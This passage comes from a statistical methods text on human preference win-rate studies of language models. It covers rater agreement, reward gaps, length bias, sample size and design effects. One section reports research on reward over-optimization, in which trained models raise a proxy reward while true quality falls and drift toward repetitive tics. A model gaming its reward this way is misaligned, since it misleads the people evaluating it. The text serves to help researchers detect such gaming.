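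In a win-rate study, kappa also depends on how the researchers label the choices. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the new model's answer on every prompt. Raw agreement is 68 percent. If the labels are "new model" and "old model", chance agreement is also 68 percent and kappa is 0. If the labels are "left" and "right", and each model appears equally often on each side, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.36. The choices and the 80 percent win rate are the same in both cases. The kappa of 0 means only that raters don't agree beyond chance on which prompts the old model answered better.

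A kappa or alpha near zero can also mean that people really disagree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports an alpha close to zero with choices labelled by screen position, and an average of 0.048 with choices labelled by model. Raters didn't favour either option enough to raise chance agreement much, so raw agreement must have been only a few points above 50 percent.

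*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends kappa or alpha instead of percentage agreement. For win-rate studies, it is better to report percentage agreement and one of these coefficients, along with the labels and how often raters chose each model. Otherwise readers can't tell whether kappa is low because raters often disagreed or because they mostly chose the same model.

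### The agreement ceiling

Human disagreement also limits how well any judge can do when researchers score it against single human judgments, because no judge can match both people when they choose different answers to the same pair. The agreement ceiling is the match rate of a judge that always picks the answer most people prefer.

The formula for agreement on one pair, q² + (1 − q)², can also be written as 1/2 + 2 × (q − 1/2)². Averaging over all the pairs in a study gives raw agreement:

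A = 1/2 + 2 × average of (q − 1/2)²

On each pair, the perfect judge matches a random person with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. This is 1/2 plus the distance between q and 1/2. The ceiling is therefore:

ceiling = 1/2 + average distance between q and 1/2

Raw agreement depends on the average squared distance, so it doesn't determine the ceiling exactly, but it does set limits. An average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance, which gives the upper limit. No distance can be more than 1/2, so each squared distance is at most half the distance itself, which gives the lower limit:

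A ≤ ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √((2A − 1) ÷ 4)

| Raw agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |

At a given level of agreement between raters, the ceiling on how often a judge can match a single rater is highest when every pair divides raters in the same proportion. At 70 percent agreement, that split is about 82 to 18, so a perfect judge would match a rater about 82 percent of the time. The ceiling is lowest when raters all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. If they all agree on 40 percent of pairs and split evenly on the other 60 percent, agreement is again 70 percent, but a perfect judge would match a rater on only half of the split pairs. Its overall match rate would be 40 percent plus half of 60 percent, or 70 percent.

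Studies with several judgments per pair can narrow the range. In *DramaGrow*, five raters judged each of 96 pairs and could also call a pair hard to distinguish. All five gave the same verdict on 54 pairs, four did on 20, three did on 21, and one pair split two, two and one. The most popular verdict on each pair matches 415 of the 480 judgments, or 86 percent. That is probably too high, because each rater helped to choose the verdict. If the 21 pairs were 3–2 splits, and an even split among four raters counts as half a match, each rater matches the majority of the other four about 80 percent of the time. That is probably too low, because the majority of four people won't always match what most people prefer. The ceiling is therefore likely to be between 80 and 86 percent. The study included 30 pairs with interventions intended to affect preferences, which may have made agreement higher than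 it would be on ordinary pairs.

If each pair has a right answer, raw agreement also limits how accurate the raters can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, when raters tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. With many raters and 70 percent agreement, the limit is about 84 percent. For choices between two answers, the formula above gives a tighter limit of 82 percent. Neither formula gives a minimum accuracy, because raters who share a misconception can agree often and still be wrong.

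### When a model judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other

Researchers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as two people agree with each other. This shows that, on individual comparisons, the judge predicts a random person's choice about as well as another random person would. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge is as good as the consensus of many people. If two people agree 70 percent of the time, a judge that always picked the consensus choice might agree with a random person 82 percent of the time.

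A judge can also agree with people often without reading the answers. If 80 percent of people prefer the new model's answer on every prompt, two people agree 68 percent of the time, but a judge that always picks the new model agrees with a person 80 percent of the time. When one model wins easily, a judge's agreement with people can therefore exceed their agreement with each other and still be weak evidence that the judge evaluates answers well.

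When two models are close in quality, the main danger is systematic error. Suppose each pair has a right answer, the new model is better on exactly half the pairs, and each rater has an independent 18 percent chance of choosing wrongly. Two raters will agree about 70 percent of the time, and the human win rate will be close to 50 percent because their errors favour each model equally often. Suppose a judge is also wrong on 18 percent of pairs, but always in the new model's favour, perhaps because it tends to pick longer answers. It will agree with each rater about 70 percent of the time, as often as the raters agree with each other, but the new model's win rate under this judge will be 68 percent.

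*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) used a model to score how well AI-generated images matched a description, from 0 to 2. Four people also scored 168 of the images. The model's kappa with each person ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, while the average between two people was 0.53, so by this test the model was as reliable as a person.

Xu and colleagues then asked two people to score images made under four conditions from the same 40 prompts. The judge put one condition 0.38 points above another, but the human scores differed by only 0.03. This mismatch was 2.2 standard errors, and the other three contrasts agreed more closely. If the four contrasts were independent, chance would produce at least one mismatch that large about 1 time in 10. The evidence of bias is therefore only suggestive, but the study shows why researchers should check the judge on the comparison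 they care about. The earlier test had too few images per condition to detect a bias below about 0.45 points.

### How much random errors cost in power

Disagreement has a cost that is easy to calculate if every pair has a right answer and raters sometimes miss it by chance. Suppose each judgment is right with probability p, regardless of the pair, and errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

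A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives 2p − 1 = √(2A − 1)

Let the new model be better on a share 1/2 + m of the pairs, so that m is the preference margin that error-free raters would show. Real raters choose the new model when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong. Its expected win rate is:

(1/2 + m) × p + (1/2 − m) × (1 − p) = 1/2 + m × (2p − 1)

Random errors therefore multiply the margin by √(2A − 1). The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (2A − 1). The table shows the effect when the new model is better on 60 percent of pairs and the study aims for 80 percent power with one judgment per pair.

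| Raw agreement | Accuracy of each judgment | Expected win rate | Judgments needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 196 | 1 time |
| 75% | 85% | 57.1% | about 390 | 2 times |
| 70% | 82% | 56.3% | about 490 | 2.5 times |
| 65% | 77% | 55.5% | about 650 | 3.3 times |

A study could need even more judgments if some pairs are much harder than others. In the extreme case where 40 percent of pairs are obvious and raters guess on the rest, agreement is still 70 percent, but the margin shrinks to 40 percent of its error-free size instead of 63 percent. The study would then need 6.25 times as many judgments as one with error-free raters.

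These factors compare real raters with hypothetical raters who make no errors. They are useful when the expected margin comes from a source with fewer rating errors, such as an expert panel that discussed each pair, and the new study will use ordinary single judgments. **An observed win rate already includes the effect of rater errors, so the factors don't apply to it.** If past human studies suggest a win rate of 56 percent, the planning formula gives about 545 judgments, and multiplying that by 2.5 would count the same errors twice. Low agreement also doesn't make 115 wins in 200 independent judgments less significant.

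### Disagreement as error

Raters sometimes skim, misread the prompt, miss a false statement or press the wrong button. The most direct way to measure how inconsistent this makes them is to show them the same pair twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often raters repeat their own judgments. Ten people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to no preference rather than to the other answer.

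If people agree with their own past choices only 68 percent of the time, inconsistency alone could produce the agreement rates typical of win-rate studies. But the 68 percent figure comes from only 75 repeats, and even if those were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 57 to 79 percent.

Some disagreements also disappear when people discuss them. In Stiennon et al., researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that one person had often noticed something the other had missed, but some may also have given way to a persuasive colleague, since judgments made after a discussion are no longer independent.

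### Disagreement as taste

Other disagreements last because people want different things from an answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of human preferences in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of pairs in one collection and 24 percent in the other.

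Three of the researchers then read 50 of the disputed pairs from each collection and labelled the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair. They concluded that more than 75 percent of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Length was the most common cause, at 38 percent in one collection and 44 percent in the other. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or considered less serious, contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

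Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than rater error. Their method supports a weaker conclusion, because they could see that one answer was longer but didn't test whether the people who chose it would reliably choose the longer answer again.

Studies that follow individual raters provide stronger evidence. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated eight systems' answers to the same 290 items. Alpha was only 0.014, but the disagreement was largely systematic, because the raters consistently favoured different systems from one another. The differences between systems were highly significant when the analysis treated these three raters as the only ones of interest, but not when it treated them as a sample from a larger population (p = 0.76).

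Professional designers also have lasting differences in taste. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five designers compared images from four models on nine qualities. For each prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of images. No designer's choices formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although random choices among four images would do so 62.5 percent of the time. Each designer was therefore consistent, at least within one sitting, but the designers agreed with one another only moderately. Agreement was close to that of people ranking sushi or films and well below that of people judging the quality of photo-style images. It was about twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony.

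Both explanations are therefore partly right, and how much each one explains depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, traces it to the material, the raters and the design of the task, and separates random variation from systematic differences. Kraus and Kroll expect a single right answer when raters count the words in a document, but not when raters judge whether a text is sexist. They also warn against using strict rules to force agreement. In one project they describe, researchers defined violence on television so precisely that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

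A study can estimate both shares by asking each rater to repeat some pairs. If people repeat their own choices R percent of the time and two people agree A percent of the time, then 100 − R measures inconsistency and R − A measures lasting differences in taste. If agreement is 70 percent, then 25 of the 30 points of disagreement come from taste when repetition is 95 percent, and all 30 come from inconsistency when repetition is 70 percent. People who remember their first choice will seem more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come after a delay and with the answers in the opposite order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for ratings of how similar two answers were. Raters were highly consistent with themselves, but alpha between them was only 0.37 for overall similarity.

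The meaning of a 60 percent win rate depends on whether raters disagree because of error or taste. If the disagreement is error, the new model is better on more than 60 percent of prompts, and careful raters would show a larger margin. If it is taste, people may in fact prefer the new model 60 percent of the time. Training the raters to agree would then hide the 40 percent of choices that went the other way.

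### When a majority vote helps

Some studies collect three or five judgments per pair and keep only the majority choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The noise model would predict an increase to 78 percent if every pair split people in the same proportion, and no increase if some pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly split. Most of their pairs therefore seem to have had a clear favourite that single raters sometimes missed or didn't share.

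A majority vote is most useful when researchers need a dependable label for each pair, for example to test a model judge. If two raters agree 70 percent of the time and their errors are random, a single judgment is right 82 percent of the time, a majority of three 91 percent, and a majority of five 95 percent.

Comparing two models by majority vote requires fewer prompts but more judgments. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the new model is better on 60 percent of pairs and the target is 80 percent power.

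| Raw agreement | One judgment per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 650 pairs, 650 judgments | 360 pairs, 1,080 judgments | 280 pairs, 1,390 judgments |
| 70% | 490 pairs, 490 judgments | 290 pairs, 870 judgments | 240 pairs, 1,190 judgments |
| 75% | 390 pairs, 390 judgments | 250 pairs, 750 judgments | 220 pairs, 1,090 judgments |

Majority votes make sense when suitable prompts are scarce or producing the answers is expensive. When the main cost is paying raters, collecting one judgment on each of many pairs gives more power for the same money.

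More votes don't help when people are evenly divided. On the clean speech recordings, Asonitis and colleagues had 15 votes per pair, but the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53 percent of the time.

When raters disagree because their tastes differ, taking a majority vote also changes what the study measures. If 60 percent of people prefer the new model's answer on every prompt, single judgments give a win rate of 60 percent. Majority votes give 64.8 percent with three raters, 68.3 percent with five, and close to 100 percent with a very large panel. Ziegler and colleagues reported how often a majority of three raters preferred their trained model, so readers can't directly compare those figures with win rates from single judgments.

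## Converting a win rate into a difference in true reward

A win rate of 60 percent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41 if the new model is better by the same amount on every prompt. If its advantage varies from prompt to prompt, the average gap that produces the same win rate is usually larger, but it can be negative.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, its reward, and assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between the two scores:

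probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

The probability that a person chooses one answer over another is the logistic function of the reward gap between them. It is 50 percent when the gap is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, 88 percent when it is 2 and 98 percent when it is 4. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model with this formula, adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

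Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

gap = ln(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of reward is about 174 Elo points.

| Win rate | Reward gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 14 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 58.5% | 0.34 | 60 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
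| 65% | 0.62 | 108 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |

The size of a unit of reward depends on the raters. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If they guessed at random on a third of their judgments, they would choose it only 65 percent of the time, and the apparent gap would be 0.64. Reward gaps from studies with different raters or instructions are therefore not directly comparable.

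Gaps should also add up. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time. The gaps are 0.405 and 0.847, which add up to about 1.25, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C about 77.8 percent of the time.

Converting win rates into reward differences makes it possible to estimate how often one model would beat another when raters haven't compared them directly. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), raters compared several models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. A model trained with reinforcement learning won 55.1 percent of the time, and its starting model won 44.3 percent. Their rewards relative to Davinci003 are therefore 0.20 and −0.23, a difference of 0.43. The trained model should then beat its starting model about 61 percent of the time, though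 only a direct comparison could confirm this.

### When the gap varies from prompt to prompt

Converting a study's overall win rate in this way assumes that the gap is the same on every pair, but typical agreement rates show that it varies. If the gap were 0.34 on every pair, two raters would agree only 51 percent of the time. Raters typically agree 65 to 75 percent of the time, so many gaps are larger, and a win rate near 50 percent means that they go in both directions.

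Suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The logistic function is awkward to average over a normal distribution, so statisticians often replace it with a normal curve that differs from it by less than one percentage point:

probability of preferring the new model's answer ≈ Φ(gap ÷ 1.7)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The formula, called the probit approximation, treats each rater as perceiving the true gap plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.7, and choosing the new model's answer if the sum is positive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a similar formula to train reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer.

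Two raters of the same pair share its true gap but make separate errors. The correlation between their perceived gaps is the share of the variance that comes from the pairs:

ρ = s² ÷ (s² + 1.7²)

If the average gap is close to zero, the probability that they choose the same answer is:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

The formula has a geometric explanation. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the positions of one random point along two axes that meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and its positions along the axes have opposite signs in a fraction arccos(ρ) ÷ π of directions. In the rest, the signs match and the raters agree.

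At 65 percent agreement, ρ is 0.454 and the gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.55. The overall win rate follows from the same assumptions:

win rate = Φ(m ÷ √(s² + 1.7²))

A study with 272 independent judgments has a minimum detectable difference of 8.5 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 58.5 percent. Φ(0.215) is 0.585 and √(1.55² + 1.7²) is 2.30, so the average gap is 0.215 × 2.30, or about 0.49, compared with 0.34 from the simple conversion. Even with this advantage, the new model would give the worse answer on about 37 percent of prompts.

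At 75 percent agreement, the standard deviation rises to 2.64, and the same win rate corresponds to an average gap of 0.67. The table shows the smallest average gap that a study can detect with 80 percent power, assuming one judgment per prompt.

| Independent judgments | Win rate | Same gap on every prompt | 65% agreement | 70% agreement | 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
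| 200 | 59.9% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 272 | 58.5% | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 58.1% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 56.3% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The detectable gap grows with agreement because the logistic curve is flat at both ends. If 95 percent of people prefer one answer, a small change in either answer's quality changes few choices, and more pairs are like this when agreement is higher. Careless raters make the unit of reward larger, so a given number of units represents a bigger difference in quality, and a smaller detectable gap in those units doesn't make such raters better. Relative to the spread of the gaps, the average advantage that the 272-judgment study can detect falls from 0.32 standard deviations at 65 percent agreement to 0.26 at 75 percent.

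These figures depend on assuming a normal distribution and treating all disagreement as random error. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, each person has a different reward gap for the same pair, and the table describes only an average over people.

### How a model can win more often and be worse on average

If the gaps are spread symmetrically around their average, a true win rate above 50 percent means the average gap is positive. If the spread is lopsided, the average gap can be negative even when the win rate is above 50 percent, or positive when it is below.

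Suppose a new model's answers are better by 1 unit on 75 percent of prompts and worse by 4 units on the other 25 percent. People prefer its answers 73.1 percent of the time on the first group and 1.8 percent on the second:

win rate = 0.75 × 73.1% + 0.25 × 1.8% ≈ 55%

average gap = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25

The new model wins, but training has lowered the average reward. A larger study would only make the 55 percent more precise.

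An answer that is worse by 4 units already loses almost every time, so making it even worse hardly affects the win rate. If the bad answers were worse by 40 units instead of 4, the win rate would fall by less than half a percentage point, while the average gap would fall from −0.25 to −9.25.

This matters most for rare, serious failures, such as dangerous medical advice. A failure on 1 percent of prompts can't reduce the win rate by more than 1 percentage point, however much harm it does. In a study with 200 different prompts, there is also a 13 percent chance that such a failure never appears. If no failures appear in 200 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

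More judgments of the same pairs would not reveal how serious the failures are. At a gap of −4, about 1 rater in 56 prefers the worse answer, and at −8 about 1 in 3,000, so a few raters would probably reject the worse answer unanimously in either case. Researchers who care about serious failures should count them separately, ask raters how serious each one is, and include prompts likely to cause them.

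The same problem arises when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and greatly harms the students who need the money.

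In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the difference in true reward can be. In their example, a small minority strongly prefers one option and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives, with the groups balanced so that every win rate is exactly 50 percent. If the strongest possible preference is a gap of 5 units, the minority's option provides about 2.5 times as much average benefit as any other. When each person makes only one comparison, no method of counting the choices can identify that option, even with unlimited data.

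Both papers show what can happen in a constructed case, but they don't measure how often it happens. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that preference learning does rank answers by their average benefit if differences between people, and other influences missing from the data, affect every answer in the same random way. That assumption is plausible when two models make similar kinds of mistakes, but less so when one is usually a little better and occasionally much worse.

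### Length and other influences on the margin

Even if the conversion is correct, the gap measures whatever influenced the raters, which may include features the researchers don't consider part of quality. Answer length is the best-studied example.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 lawyers evaluate Claude Opus 4.6's answers to 30 legal tasks. They varied the quality by asking the model for excellent, good or intermediate work. Across 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer requested at the higher quality level 66.9 percent of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether the lawyers preferred quality or length.

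The researchers then asked 12 of the lawyers for 300 more judgments. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. The same lawyers had preferred the excellent answers in 70.3 percent of the original comparisons. With the lengths reversed, they preferred them in 43.7 percent, a drop of 26.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

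Yang and colleagues separated the two influences with a simple calculation. They assumed that length adds L points to the win rate when the excellent answer is longer and subtracts L points when it is shorter, while everything else contributes Q points both times:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length was therefore associated with about 66 percent of the original 20.3-point margin, and the win rate at equal lengths would be about 57 percent. The reward gap shrinks from 0.86 to 0.28. Detecting the original margin with 80 percent power takes about 48 independent judgments, but detecting the remaining 7 points takes 400.

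The 66 percent is very uncertain. The interval for the share not associated with length runs from 5.8 to 56.5 percent. Some of the 66 percent may also not be bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more relevant issues, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them in other ways. But one result suggests that some lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level answer about as strongly when the difference in length was small as when it was large. If they had valued the extra content, a larger difference should probably have strengthened their preference.

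Length had a smaller effect in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. Adjusting for it reduced their models' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, and the larger model still won about 65 percent of the time. They had limited the human-written summaries to a narrow range of lengths, which probably helped keep the effect small. In *AlpacaFarm*, reinforcement learning more than doubled the average length of answers, and raters preferred longer ones, so part of the trained model's 55.1 percent win rate may be due to length.

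A small study can't adjust reliably for every such influence, but it can report the average length of each model's answers and how often raters chose the longer one. If the new model's answers are almost always longer, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. The researchers would have to produce answers of similar length or reverse the difference in length, as Yang and colleagues did.

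### Whether a small study can detect over-optimization

Recent models are still affected by reward over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model against reward models based on human choices. The proxy reward kept rising for 200 training steps, while scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for clinical counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for creative writing.

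*AlpacaFarm* found the same rise and fall when 16 screened raters judged answers to general instructions that Stiennon and colleagues had found with summaries. Both studies had people evaluate models at several levels of optimization. A typical small study compares only the finished model with its starting point, so it can't show whether the finished model has passed its peak.

In *AlpacaFarm*, the starting model won 44.3 percent of comparisons with Davinci003, and the best trained model won 55.1 percent. Suppose further training had reduced the trained model's win rate to 50 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the over-trained model would still beat the starting model about 56 percent of the time, so a study comparing those two would show an improvement. Researchers would have to compare the over-trained model with an earlier version from the same training run to see the decline.

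In a direct comparison of the two versions, the over-trained one would win about 45 percent of the time, which takes about 780 independent judgments to detect with 80 percent power. Comparing each version with Davinci003 instead would take about 1,570 judgments per version, or 3,140 in total, because both win rates would have sampling error. Using the same prompts for both versions might reduce that total somewhat.

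With 200 judgments for each version against a common opponent, a study can reliably detect only a fall in win rate of 14 percentage points or more. With *AlpacaFarm*'s 805 judgments, the threshold is about 7 points. Studies of the usual size can therefore detect a large drop in quality but will often miss the start of a decline.

Some of *AlpacaFarm*'s results fall into this uncertain range. One method generates many answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Choosing from 1,024 answers gives a higher average proxy reward than choosing from 16, but the human win rates were 50.7 and 51 percent respectively. In another test, the researchers trained a model on choices from simulated raters, which were language models with added random errors. Training raised the simulated win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent, while the human win rate went from 44 to 43 percent. Each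 human figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 95 percent interval for the change runs from roughly −6 to +4 points. The proxy clearly overstated the improvement, but these data are too imprecise to tell whether the true reward fell.

Choosing which versions to compare is also hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters began to decline almost immediately under DPO and similar methods, while a model with 6.9 billion was less prone to early decline. Gao and colleagues found that the distance a model has moved from its starting point is a poor way to compare over-optimization across methods, because reinforcement learning moves a model further than best-of-n selection before reaching the same stage. Researchers can use an automatic benchmark to find a likely peak, then use their human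 judgments for a single comparison between that version and the final one.

Comparing answers in pairs can also miss over-optimization that appears only across many answers. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". A rater who reads just one of these has no reason to object to it. Raters who judge many pairs may notice the repetition, but if each rater judges only a few, the study could miss it completely, so researchers should also read a large sample of one model's answers together.

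A small set of human ratings may be more useful before training than after it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use ratings of existing answers to predict how much people will benefit from optimizing a given proxy:

gain ≈ A × √d + B × d

Here d measures how far optimization has shifted the mix of answers. A measures how strongly the proxy and the human ratings rise together, and B corrects for the curve's bend. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off. In their example, researchers with several ratings for each of 300 answers use the formula to decide whether to generate and optimize over 1,000 more.

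The forecasts were more accurate than those based on A alone, but they apply only to gentle optimization. When Choi and colleagues tested real DPO training and scored the results with a reward model, the gain was about half what the idealized calculation gives for the same amount of change. They also warn that a negative B doesn't predict a later fall. The method can help researchers decide whether a proxy is worth optimizing, but not when to stop optimizing it.

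### Whether there is a single reward to measure

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one set of scores explains everyone's choices, but people's preferences may not fit any such set. Suppose a third of people rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, and two-thirds prefer B to C. From these two win rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 80 percent will prefer A to C, but only 33 percent do.

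This problem appears only when researchers compare three or more models, as on a leaderboard, because with two models some reward gap will always match the single win rate. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to the choices of people with very different needs. They prove that, in the worst case, its top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

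Zhang and Ranganath respond to such difficulties by making the win rate itself the goal. They set two conditions for any measure of a model based on preference data. For a single prompt and two fixed answers, the measure must rise with the share of people who prefer the model's answer. Across many prompts and answers, it must weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that a measure can meet both conditions only if it applies some increasing function to the share of people who prefer the model's answer in each case, then averages the results.

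Leaving the shares unchanged gives the ordinary win rate. Converting them to log-odds gives the average reward gap if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The theorem therefore supports win rates in general but doesn't determine which version to use. In the earlier example with gaps of +1 and −4, the new model comes out ahead on the ordinary win rate and the old one on the log-odds version, and both versions meet the conditions. The choice depends on how much a heavy loss should count, which depends on how people will use the model.

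The ordinary win rate is more practical for small studies than the log-odds version because one judgment per pair is enough to estimate it without bias. The average of these single choices equals, in expectation, the average share of people who prefer the new model. The log-odds version requires estimating that share for each pair, which takes many raters, and it becomes infinite whenever all the raters of a pair agree. A small study should report the win rate as its main result. If it also reports a reward gap, it should state the assumed spread of gaps and show how much the answer changes under other plausible values.

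## Dividing judgments among prompts and raters, and computing the interval

For a fixed number of judgments, the win rate is usually most precise when every judgment is on a different pair and many raters share the work. In a small panel, each rater's leaning affects dozens of judgments, so 300 judgments from six raters may give only as much precision as about 121 independent ones. A confidence interval computed as if all the judgments were independent can be half as wide as it should be.

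### Three sources of variance

The uncertainty in a win rate depends on which prompts the researchers drew, which raters they recruited, and chance in each judgment. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is the sum of three parts:

variance = prompt variance ÷ prompts + rater variance ÷ raters + remaining variance ÷ judgments

Prompt variance measures how much the share of people who prefer the new model differs from pair to pair. It includes random variation in the generated answers, because most studies use only one answer per model for each prompt. Rater variance measures how much raters' personal win rates would differ if each rater judged a very large number of pairs. The remaining variance comes from everything else, such as lapses of attention and one rater's unusual reaction to one pair. Near a win rate of 50 percent, the three variances add up to about 0.25, the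 variance of a coin flip.

Each part shrinks only when its divisor grows, so more judgments from the same people on the same pairs reduce only the last part.

The sources of variance to include in the interval depend on the claim. If a company cares only about the 50 prompts in its study, it can leave out the prompt variance. Rater variance should nearly always be included, because few papers are meant to show only that six particular people prefer the new model.

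### The design effect

Dividing the rater variance by the total gives the intraclass correlation for raters, and dividing the prompt variance by the total gives the one for pairs. Suppose each pair receives k judgments and each rater gives m. A study with n judgments then has n ÷ k pairs and n ÷ m raters, and the variance becomes:

(total variance ÷ n) × [k × pair correlation + m × rater correlation + (1 − pair correlation − rater correlation)]

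The part before the brackets is the variance of n independent judgments. The part in brackets is the design effect, which simplifies to:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × pair correlation + (m − 1) × rater correlation

Suppose a study collects 300 judgments, each on a different pair, and the rater correlation is 0.03. With one judgment per pair, k − 1 is zero and the pair term disappears. If six raters give 50 judgments each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.03 = 2.47, and the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 2.47, or about 121. If thirty raters give ten judgments each, the design effect falls to 1.27 and the effective sample size rises to 236. The planning formula then gives a minimum detectable difference of 12.7 points with six raters and 9.1 points with thirty.

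| Raters sharing 300 judgments | Effective sample size, correlation 0.03 | Minimum detectable difference | Effective sample size, correlation 0.10 | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 121 | 12.7 points | 51 | 19.6 points |
| 12 | 174 | 10.6 points | 88 | 14.9 points |
| 30 | 236 | 9.1 points | 158 | 11.1 points |
| 300 | 300 | 8.1 points | 300 | 8.1 points |

Even a correlation of 0.03 means that raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the average is 50 percent, about a third of raters would be below 41 or above 59 percent. At a correlation of 0.10, the standard deviation is about 16 points.

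The effective sample size can't exceed the number of raters divided by the rater correlation, however many judgments each rater gives. For six raters and a correlation of 0.03, the limit is 200, so the study can't reliably detect a margin below 9.9 points. Doubling the judgments from 300 to 600 raises the effective sample size from 121 to 151, while keeping 300 judgments and recruiting six more raters raises it to 174.

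### One judgment on many pairs or several on few

When the win rate is near 50 percent, the pair correlation is twice the raw agreement rate minus 1, so agreement of 65 to 75 percent means a pair correlation of 0.30 to 0.50. At other win rates, it is roughly the kappa researchers would get by labelling each choice with the name of the chosen model.

These correlations are large, so repeated judgments of the same pair add much less information than judgments of new pairs. The table shows how much information 300 judgments provide when each comes from a different rater.

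| Judgments per pair | Pairs | Effective sample size at 65% agreement | At 70% | At 75% | Minimum detectable difference at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 8.1 points |
| 3 | 100 | 188 | 167 | 150 | 10.8 points |
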